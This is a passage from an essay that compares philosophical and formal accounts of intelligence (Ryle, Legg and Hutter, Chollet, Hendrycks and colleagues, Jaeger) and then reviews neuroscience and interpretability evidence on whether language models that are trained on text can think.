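### Ryle: performing well and correcting oneself

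For Ryle, intelligence is a disposition, a standing tendency to act in certain ways as circumstances require. Someone who knows how to play chess tends to play it well, but playing well is not enough. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, but we don't call either intelligent. *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017) quotes passages in which Ryle adds that an intelligent performer is ready "to detect and correct lapses", to improve on successes and to learn from other people's examples. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from start to finish has not properly learned them. The child must also be able to answer questions in any order and work out how many toes there are in a room with six people.

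Ryle argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent because an inner act of thinking about rules comes before it. On that view, a good chess player first considers a principle of chess and then applies it. But people can also consider principles intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act, that earlier act would need another, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that the player's intelligence lies in how the player plays. He wrote that for a tennis player, using his wits and playing the game are "one single occupation".

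Calling a performance intelligent still adds something to a description of the movements. Ryle explained this with the example of a migrating bird. "The bird is migrating" tells people more than "the bird is flying south", but it adds the pattern to which the flight belongs, not a second, hidden event. Ryle called dispositions that show themselves in many different ways "multi-track". Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, compares them to a bank balance, which consists of indefinitely many facts about what the bank would do if, for example, the customer asked a machine for cash. How the bank keeps track of these facts is a "wires and pulleys" question for technicians.

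Gilbert Ryle, who made the term "category mistake" famous, would have been suspicious of a critic who watched a model perform well in varied circumstances and then demanded something further behind the performance. If the further thing is another process inside the machine, one can ask whether that process is intelligent, and the same demand then applies to it, leading to a regress.

The critics' best reply is to stop claiming that intelligence requires a hidden ingredient and argue instead that the models' dispositions are too narrow or too rigid. Ryle's examples of the clock and the seal suggest that he would have taken this argument seriously. According to Bäckström and Gustafsson, he regarded the difference between skill and mere habit as a difference of category. Drill produces copies of earlier performances, whereas training gives pupils the judgement to find the right action in an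 open-ended range of circumstances. If language models are merely drilled, calling them skilled would be a category mistake in Ryle's sense.

To show that a model is merely drilled, however, a critic has to examine what it does when circumstances change. The calculator fails this test because it cannot notice or correct a mistake. The orangutan passes if it would also adapt to a different lock or to a keeper who came back early. The agent, unlike the seal, detects and corrects its own mistake. It is less clear that the agent learns from the mistake, because it may repeat it next week unless it has a record of what happened.

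Ryle also reserved the word "intelligent" for "the persons responsible" for what the clock and the seal do, so a critic might credit the agent's work to its engineers. This is convincing for a clock because its maker settled in advance everything it would do. But an agent can repair a program its engineers have never seen, and crediting them for that repair is less convincing, much as we don't credit teachers with every problem their former pupils solve.

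### Legg and Hutter: succeeding in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs, flies and machines alike. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
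- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so the environment determines what counts as success.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
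- Σ is a sum over all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the result, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that notices this and changes its guess will win more, so adaptable agents tend to have a higher V.

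The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simple environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. IQ tests also rely on this preference. People who are asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 are supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58.

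Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low score on this measure because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter show that even a simple program that records which actions led to reward would score higher. The calculator is narrower than Deep Blue, so it would be near the bottom. The orangutan would do much better, and its lack of language would not count against it, because the measure uses rewards in place of instructions. The agent can attempt a very wide range of tasks given as text, so it should also do well, but nobody knows whether it would score higher than the orangutan.

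Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weighting can also be challenged, because K depends on the programming language used. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds only a limited number of bits. Even so, 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight about a millionfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

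Legg and Hutter openly disregard what is inside the agent. They would accept even an impossibly large table of stored answers as intelligent if it succeeded widely enough. But years before Gopnik compared models to libraries, they asked whether a library is intelligent, and answered that knowledge is not enough without the ability to use it effectively for some purpose. Their measure distinguishes the agent from a library because the agent uses what it knows when it repairs the program.

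### Chollet: learning a lot from a little

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone, because developers can buy performance. They can build the solution into a system, or supply so much training data that few situations are new to it. No human being is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. A chess program's skill is no evidence of this, since its developers may have given it no other ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how efficiently a system turns its initial knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified notation, his formula is:

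I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value people place on solving it. C is a curriculum, or course of training, that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. GD, the generalisation difficulty, measures how much a solution that works in new situations must add to the system's initial knowledge and to the simplest solution that worked in training. P (priors) is the relevant information the system had at the start, and E (experience) is the relevant new information it received in training. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks but one needed a quarter as much information, that system scores four times as high.

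The calculator scores zero because its makers built in the whole solution and left nothing to learn. Chollet writes that such a program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" used to write down a proof, since the intelligence was in the engineer's thinking. This is close to a charge of category error, because Chollet accuses people of confusing a process with its product.

Whether the charge applies to language models depends on what counts as the system. Chollet treats the procedure that trains a neural network to play a game as an intelligent system, and the finished network as a mere "skill program". A language model with fixed weights also looks like a skill program. But he also counts as intelligent any program that can examine a new puzzle and write a second program to solve it, and a 2026 agent can do that. The agent's score depends on how much it had already learned about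 the task in training. The training text contains a great deal about software, so repairing an old program may show less intelligence on this definition than succeeding at something unfamiliar. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test for this, and language models did very badly on them at first but later solved many. The orangutan does well if it worked out the lock in a few attempts, since it cannot have inherited any knowledge of locks.

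Chollet offers his definition as useful for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The doubt is reasonable, because someone who took decades to master a subject and can now solve problems in it that no one else can might score lower than a quick learner who gave up early.

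### Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing how people's results on different mental tests vary together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without consulting this literature.

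| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

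Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which includes recalling the ending of a story a user showed the model the day before. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. A late-2026 agent would presumably do better still. It can also keep notes between sessions, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not give full credit for this. They use the term "capability contortion" for relying on long prompts or external searches to make up for a memory that does not learn from experience.

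Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could earn nine points for speed but be unable to retain anything new, and he doubts that such a system could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

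The calculator would earn perhaps one point, for doing sums quickly. The orangutan would also score very low, since most of the tests use English and none measures physical skill. Yet the orangutan may remember its keeper's habits for years, which is the sort of ability that GPT-5 lacked entirely. The total therefore measures how closely a system resembles an educated human, so a low total does not show that an animal is stupid. Legg and Hutter also worried about giving human tests to machines. Using such tests means assuming that the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering that kind of question, which is a safe assumption about a person but not about a computer.

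### Jaeger: seven requirements

Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adopts a list of the minimum characteristics of general intelligence from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat:

1. reasoning, especially drawing inferences
2. problem solving
3. learning
4. using common-sense knowledge
5. defining and adjusting one's own goals
6. dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
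7. creating new representations of acquired knowledge

Jaeger argues that only the first three can have a proper formal description, and that algorithms therefore cannot manage the other four. This doesn't follow, because neural networks learn from examples to recognise cats in photographs, even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense. Jaeger could reply that the models only mimic common sense, but then he would no longer be describing a difference in what they can do.

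The calculator solves problems only in a minimal sense and has none of the other characteristics. The orangutan plausibly has all seven, at least in a modest form. The agent reasons, solves problems and learns within a session, and it seems to cope with some ambiguity. But it did not choose its own goal, which Jaeger considers a decisive difference between algorithms and living things.

### Where the verdicts diverge

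| Account | Pocket calculator | Orangutan | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Not intelligent | Intelligent, if it would adapt to changed circumstances | Intelligent within a task, but lasting learning is doubtful |
| Legg and Hutter | Near the bottom | Far above the calculator | Probably high, but unmeasured |
| Chollet | Zero | High, if it needed few attempts | Depends on how unfamiliar the task is |
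| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 1% | Very low | No published score, probably below 100% |
| Jaeger | Not intelligent | Probably intelligent | Not intelligent, chiefly for lack of its own goals |

All five accounts exclude calculators, so someone can call a language model intelligent without having to call a calculator intelligent. The comparison in the forum post is therefore a weak objection to the defenders' position.

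Step 2 of the objection is true on all five accounts of intelligence. An orangutan cannot hold a conversation, yet it does well on four of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing only a tenth of the total score. People who call language models intelligent would do better to accept step 2 and dispute step 3, the claim that models lack whatever else intelligence requires.

The accounts reach different verdicts on the agent because they treat three of its features differently. It learned from an enormous amount of text, which counts against it for Chollet but not for Legg and Hutter. It has a poor memory for new experiences, which lowers its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' account. Its goals come from outside, which Jaeger considers disqualifying, but Legg and Hutter assume that every agent's goals come from the rewards it receives.

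Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues all treat intelligence as a matter of degree, so on their definitions someone who overrates a model's intelligence has mismeasured it. Only Jaeger's account, and Ryle's as Bäckström and Gustafsson read it, could make overrating a model a category error.

### Whether the dispute is merely verbal

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". If the two men meant different things by "AGI", both could have been right about the model.

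In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that such disagreements are common because the leading definitions measure different quantities. He examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, which is close to the position of the *Nature* commentary that Salvaggio criticised. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on performance, and failed under those based on psychological tests or efficient learning. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them himself, so his results illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

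The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, proposed testing whether a dispute is only about a word by having the parties stop using the word and try to state what they still disagree about. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Some people think the man goes round the squirrel, and others deny it. Once they stop using "go round" and describe where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, they have nothing left to dispute.

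Much of the argument about the orangutan and the agent disappears in the same way. The orangutan can climb, remember its keeper and open a lock, while the agent can repair software and explain the repair. People who accept all of this but disagree about which is "smarter" may just be weighting the same facts differently.

Other disagreements would remain even if nobody used the word "intelligence". People can disagree about how well the agent would cope with a task unlike anything in its training, how much information it would need, how much it would remember afterwards, and why it succeeds. If its successes come from one general ability, it should do fairly well on new kinds of task, but if they come from many separate tricks, it should fail unpredictably. Jaeger and his opponents disagree about whether an algorithm can deal with problems that nobody has defined in advance. These questions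 are all about what the systems can do or how they work, and evidence could help to answer them.

A disagreement about values also remains. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that some words, such as "art", both describe and praise, so people keep disputing their use even when they agree on the facts. "Intelligent" is partly such a word. The choice of definition can also have financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and that Microsoft invested a billion dollars in the company in 2019 to support building it. For practical purposes, Todd would rather replace "AGI" with narrower terms, such as an "automated coder" that could take over all of an AI project's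 programming. People could agree that such a system exists without agreeing that it is intelligent.

Chalmers's method challenges the category error objection in particular, because the objection concerns whether a word applies. A critic who gives up the word "intelligent" has to say in other terms what the models lack. Gopnik can do this, since she thinks the models do not explore the world and revise their beliefs as children do. Fenoglio can too, since he thinks they cannot answer for what they assert, but many defenders would agree with him and still call the models intelligent. A critic who only substitutes "understanding" or "a real mind" has not yet described a disagreement, and both sides would have to give up those words too.

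Chalmers allows that some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express a disagreement about them. Consciousness is a plausible example, but none of the five accounts requires it. Legg and Hutter object that defining intelligence in terms of consciousness only shifts the problem to another word that needs defining. A critic who has consciousness in mind might really disagree with the defenders, but not about intelligence in any of these five senses.

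## Language and thought: what brains show, and whether it carries over to models

Thought is one of the most concrete things that critics say language models lack. Neuroscientists have found that people do much of their reasoning outside the brain areas that handle language, and that some people who have lost most of their language still reason well. Some critics conclude that a machine trained on language has learned to talk without learning to think. The evidence about people is strong, but applying it to machines requires a further argument, which researchers have begun to test by examining how the models work internally.

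### Two kinds of competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities that people usually have together. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. For example, English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days" is acceptable although "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done. It draws on abilities not specific to language, such as reasoning, world knowledge, tracking a changing situation and understanding other people. Someone who hears "Water!" can't work out from grammar whether the speaker is dying of thirst, pointing out a stream or calling a waiter.

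A model can have formal competence with a sentence but lack functional competence. Some models could correctly use the construction in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble concluding that the semantics was better when told that the syntax was. People easily overlook such gaps because nearly all the fluent speakers they meet are people who can think. Mahowald and colleagues called it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. They also warned against inferring that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language.

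They judged that the models of the time had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but struggled with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still made mistakes with large numbers. Some models seemed to work out that a character in a story had a false belief about where an object was. But when researchers added simple controls, such as telling the character where the object really was, the models scored below chance.

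These verdicts are now out of date, since the leading models of 2026 match or exceed people on tests of advanced mathematics. Mahowald and colleagues made a more general claim that has held up better. They thought that predicting words would not be enough for functional competence, and that developers would need specialised training or separate modules for reasoning. Developers have since relied heavily on specialised training, and also let models run other programs.

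Given this distinction, step 1 of the category error objection, that models are competent at communication, is ambiguous. If it means formal competence, it leaves out much of what current models do. If it means functional competence, it includes reasoning and knowledge, so a critic who accepts it has conceded that models have much of what they are supposed to lack.

### Reasoning outside the language network

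Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. To find a volunteer's language network, researchers compare scans taken while the person reads sentences with scans taken during the reading of strings of nonsense words. The areas that respond more to sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, make up the network. Researchers then check whether these areas respond to other tasks. According to Mahowald and colleagues, the network responds to speech, writing and sign language, but not to arithmetic, logic, music, computer programs or reasoning about what other people think. Many difficult problems instead engage the "multiple demand network" in the frontal and parietal lobes, and thinking about other minds engages a "theory of mind network".

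Kean, Fung and colleagues examined logic in more detail in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (2026). They scanned 29 adults, at least 17 of whom did each task. In one task, participants saw a list of numbers change into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to discover the rule. The researchers compared this with applying a rule that participants had already been told. Another task used syllogisms. An easy one was "If the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow." A harder one required reasoning backwards, from the block being yellow to it not being large. A third task used puzzles made of geometric shapes.

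Reading sentences instead of nonsense raised the language network's signal by about 1.55 percentage points, while discovering a rule instead of applying one raised it by only 0.26 points. Making the syllogisms or shape puzzles harder did not reliably increase the signal. The network was still active during the syllogisms because participants had to read them.

A scan can show that a brain area is quiet during a task, but damage to the area is better evidence of whether the task depends on it. Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both had extensive damage to the language areas and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty, for example, telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. discovered 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40, scores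 not significantly different from those of healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of 30 shape puzzles, they solved 25 and 26, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

These results agree with earlier work by Rosemary Varley, who also took part in the new study. In 2005, Varley and colleagues reported that three men with severe aphasia could subtract with the numbers in either order and solve problems containing brackets, although they could not reliably use word order to understand a sentence. In a simpler example from The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who are shown 123 followed by 321 can recognise that 456 should be followed by 654.

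Two patients is a small sample, but aphasia this severe is rare. In larger groups, people with worse language often reason worse too, which might suggest that reasoning depends on language. Kean and colleagues reply that the relevant brain areas lie close together, so one stroke can damage several. This is a good reply because damage to neighbouring areas can explain why language and reasoning fail together, though it cannot explain how reasoning survives the near-total loss of language.

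But both men had used language for decades before they lost it, so the results show that adults can keep reasoning without language, not that children could learn to reason without it. Mahowald and colleagues note that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late, and that knowing number words predicts an adult's ability to represent exact quantities.

The scans also suggest that thought is not a single ability. Discovering rules engaged the multiple demand network, but solving syllogisms engaged other frontal and parietal areas instead. A critic who says that models lack thought should therefore consider several abilities, since a model could have some of them without the others.

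### Fluency without reasoning

Language is not sufficient for thought, because some people speak well but reason badly. The best-known example is Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which a small piece of chromosome 7 is missing. The neuroscientist Ursula Bellugi and colleagues described young people with the syndrome who spoke fluently and used unusual words but had serious difficulty with everyday reasoning. One teenager with an IQ of 49 described an elephant vividly but could not draw a recognisable one. Later researchers found the contrast less dramatic, because people with the syndrome usually have weaker language than others their age. The syndrome still shows that fluent conversation can mislead people about a speaker's other abilities.

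People with semantic dementia, a degenerative brain disease, can lose knowledge while keeping their ability to speak. They may not remember, for instance, that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures instead of words. They do not necessarily lose the ability to reason, so these cases are not the exact opposite of the aphasia cases.

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson concluded from the imaging and patient studies that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. They argue that modern humans use language mainly to communicate, and that it "only reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thinking. They accept that language has transformed human culture by letting people pass on what they know. They add that languages have the features expected of a good communication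 code, such as being concise and easy to understand in noisy conditions.

Some linguists disagree. Noam Chomsky has long held that language is chiefly an instrument of thought, and Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replied to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how S.A. and G.S. could still discover rules. An inner form of language may have survived their injuries, but both men had lost much of their ability to understand and produce grammar, so evidence of a surviving inner language would have to come from elsewhere.

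The human evidence therefore supports step 2 of the objection, that intelligence requires more than competence at communication. Step 3 is a claim about the models themselves, that they lack whatever else intelligence requires.

### From brains to chatbots

In November 2025 the writer Benjamin Riley applied this research to AI in *Large language mistake*, an essay in The Verge. Drawing on Fedorenko and colleagues, he argues that people can think without language and that language is a code for sharing thoughts. He concludes that language models emulate communication but not the separate process of thinking, so training them on more text will not make them intelligent. He writes that people who lose their speech can still reason and fall in love, but that removing the language from a language model would leave "literally nothing at all". Yann LeCun and Alison Gopnik praised the essay, and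 a federal court soon cited it, according to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a published rebuttal.

Put in steps, the argument is:

1. In people, language and thought are separate.
2. Language models are models of language.
3. So language models do not think.

The conclusion follows only if a system trained on language can learn nothing but language from it. The brain studies show how adult brains divide up the work, not what a learner can get from text, so they do not establish this premise. Suppose a model has to predict what comes after "17 × 24 =". The continuation is text, but arithmetic determines what it should be. A model that has not memorised the answer can predict it reliably only by doing something equivalent to multiplication. Training a model to predict text may therefore teach it some arithmetic, even though people do arithmetic outside their language network.

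Mahowald and colleagues make much the same point. They do not consider functional competence out of reach for language-based models, because people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into words that a model can learn some of it from those words. Evelina Fedorenko, whose research Riley relies on, co-wrote the paper. MIT's *Separating logic and language*, a news article about the logic study, says of AI only that the differences between brains and models might offer insights for building future models.

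The human language network does not respond to arithmetic or to reading code, which is part of the evidence for separating language from thought. This is a difficulty for Riley's side, because critics sometimes dismiss a model's proofs and programs on the grounds that mathematics and code are languages too. They cannot consistently do so while relying on that evidence.

The published rebuttal focuses on the word "reflects". A reflection must share some structure with what it reflects, so if language reflects thought, text contains information about how people think. *The Larger Language Mistake* describes this as a distinction between neural and informational separability. Different parts of the brain can handle language and reasoning even though sentences carry the results of both. This seems right, but it establishes only that a model might learn to reason from text, not that any model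 has done so.

The rebuttal compares taking language away from a model to taking neural activity away from a brain, which would also leave nothing. Aphasia is much more selective. S.A. lost part of his brain but kept the rest, including what he had learned over decades. Removing all language from a model also removes everything it has learned. A fairer comparison would disable the parts of a trained model that handle grammar and leave the others working.

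*The Larger Language Mistake* is less convincing about skills that are hard to put into words, such as Riley's example of riding a bicycle. The rebuttal responds that someone could infer what riding involves from a detailed description. But knowing what it involves is different from being able to do it, and text is probably a poor source for such skills. This limits what a model can learn from text, but it doesn't show that the model cannot think, since a person who has never learned to ride a bicycle can still reason.

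The rebuttal also reports an informal test in which its author gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a spoof paper with every content word replaced by "chicken". From the numbers, diagrams and layout, the model inferred that the original subject was probably image or video compression. This is weak evidence, because the spoof is famous and the model may have seen discussions of it in training.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild goes further than the rebuttal. In *Language and Thought* (2025), he argues that the success of language models shows how useful language is for reasoning. By his account, only AI systems trained extensively on language reasoned well across many subjects. His example is asking GPT-4 what happens to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. Systems trained to recognise faces or play board games had no comparable ability, and systems trained to continue videos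 struggled to do so sensibly.

Rothschild's explanation is compression. Thirty seconds of low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A sentence leaves out most of the detail in a scene and keeps what people care about, so there are far fewer possibilities to consider when working out what follows. The argument shows that text is an efficient way for a machine to learn to reason, but it does not conflict with the evidence from aphasia. Rothschild accepts that it remains unclear how far language shapes human thought, and how far thought that came before language shapes language.

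### Looking inside the models

If a model learned only language from its training, researchers should not find working mechanisms in it for other tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such mechanisms in five base models, which had 2 to 8 billion weights and were trained only to predict text.

The researchers chose five formal tasks and five functional ones. A formal task might require the model to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", or to give "trults" as the plural of the invented word "trult". A functional task might require it to track which box contained an apple, or to complete "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a number above 42.

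For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do the task almost as well as the whole model. They gave the model a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and an altered version, "The key on the cabinet", and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference between the model's answers. They then kept the connections that contributed most and replaced the signals on all the others with those from the altered phrase. They considered the circuit complete when it recovered at least 85% of the model's original performance. On average, the circuits contained between about 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

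Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways. They measured overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also ran the circuit for one task on a different task, where a score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 means it contributes nothing.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median score on the other task |
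|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for grammar shared almost as little with each other as with circuits for other tasks, so the overlap figures do not show a single language network like the one in human brains. The other measure does suggest a division, because a grammar circuit was somewhat useful for other grammar tasks but nearly useless for functional ones. The division was clearer when the researchers analysed individual artificial neurons instead of connections.

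Neither result helps Riley's argument. If the models do have separate mechanisms for functional tasks, training on text produced more than mechanisms for grammar. If they do not, the separation found in human brains does not carry over to them. A critic can fairly object that remembering what is in a box is far from deep thought. The study also cannot rule out that the overlaps are small because the models learned many separate tricks and no general ability to reason.

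In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) compared how three models represent ordinary text and factual questions with how they represent sums such as "3*1-2=?". They spelled out some of the sums in words so that the presence of digits could not explain the results. A model turns its input into long lists of numbers, which can be treated as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the model they analysed most fully, a simple classifier could use these positions to separate language from arithmetic with 100% accuracy at every layer after the input.

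This separation resembles the division in the brain, but it is not special to language and thought. The classifier could also perfectly separate ordinary text from factual questions, and sums in digits from sums in words. School mathematics problems written as stories were more revealing. The classifier placed the model's representations of them with language throughout, and by another measure they formed a group of their own. If the model read the story with one mechanism and did the sum with another, one might have expected the representations to move from the language region to the arithmetic region. Kisako and colleagues did not disable any part of the models, so their results show where the models represent arithmetic, not how they do it.

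### Rewarding the right answer

The phrase "a model of language" is most accurate for a base model, which learns to predict what people would write, whether or not it is correct. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A model that perfectly predicted what people write would therefore often give the wrong answer.

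Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, calls training on automatically checked answers reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Such training would reward "5 cents" and not "10 cents", however common the wrong answer was in the original text. Calling the resulting system only a model of language describes an earlier stage of its training.

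The models usually write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reward need not depend on how readable the chain is. Arthur cites findings that reasoning which mixes several languages can still improve a model's answers, and that meaningless filler can replace the written steps on some tasks. This suggests some of the useful computation does not depend on the words the model writes.

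If the reward adds little and mainly brings out abilities the base model already had, as a critic might argue, then the model learned those abilities by predicting text. That would be even stronger evidence against the claim that text can teach only language. The critic has a stronger case in subjects where no program can check the work. For example, no program can decide whether a condolence letter is kind, so models still learn to write one mainly from human examples and ratings.

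Arthur compared the models' effort with people's. Each of 120 participants read 40 short puzzles from a set of 160. Each puzzle gave the beginning and end of a story, and participants chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur gave the same puzzles to seven reasoning models and to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, and counted the tokens each produced while working towards an answer.

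The models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, even after Arthur allowed for puzzle length. The correlations for the reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models also tended to make mistakes on the puzzles that people found difficult. People were right 82.5% of the time on puzzles that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing.

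The comparison builds on a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda, Fedorenko and others, which found similar correlations across seven kinds of reasoning task. Critics replied that such correlations do not show that people and models reason in the same way. The objection is fair, because a complicated maze can slow down both a person and a simple search program. Arthur's experiment also does not isolate the effect of the new training. DeepSeek-V3 had the weakest correlation, 0.20, but it was not statistically distinguishable from DeepSeek-R1's. The results are still evidence against the idea that a model's effort depends only on the length of the text.

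### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller gave a different reason to think that text is not enough. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding patterns and gradually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

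The octopus can keep up with small talk. When the islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can send back suitable praise, and the islander supplies whatever meaning the reply seems to have. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which connects words to things outside language.

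Current models can give sensible advice about bears, but this does not refute the argument. Their training text includes a lot of advice from people who knew about bears, and Bender and Koller could say that the reader still supplies the meaning.

The strongest reply is that much of a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words, and that text contains these relations. Steven Piantadosi, who wrote the *Nature* paper with Fedorenko and Gibson, defended this view with Felix Hill in 2022. People blind from birth learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue, and they can reason correctly about colours. Similarly, an octopus that read enough could learn that sticks are rigid, that people can sharpen them and that bears are strong and dangerous. It could then suggest a sensible plan, even if it could not recognise a bear by sight. Harnad would regard that inability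 as a serious gap, but it would not make the reasoning behind the plan worse.

The argument also doesn't fully cover the newer training. Bender and Koller accepted that a system able to interpret the tests that accompany program code would have partial grounding, because the tests show what the code is supposed to do. A model that runs code and learns from the results has something like this grounding, but only for code, because the tests connect its words to the behaviour of programs and not to other things, such as bears.

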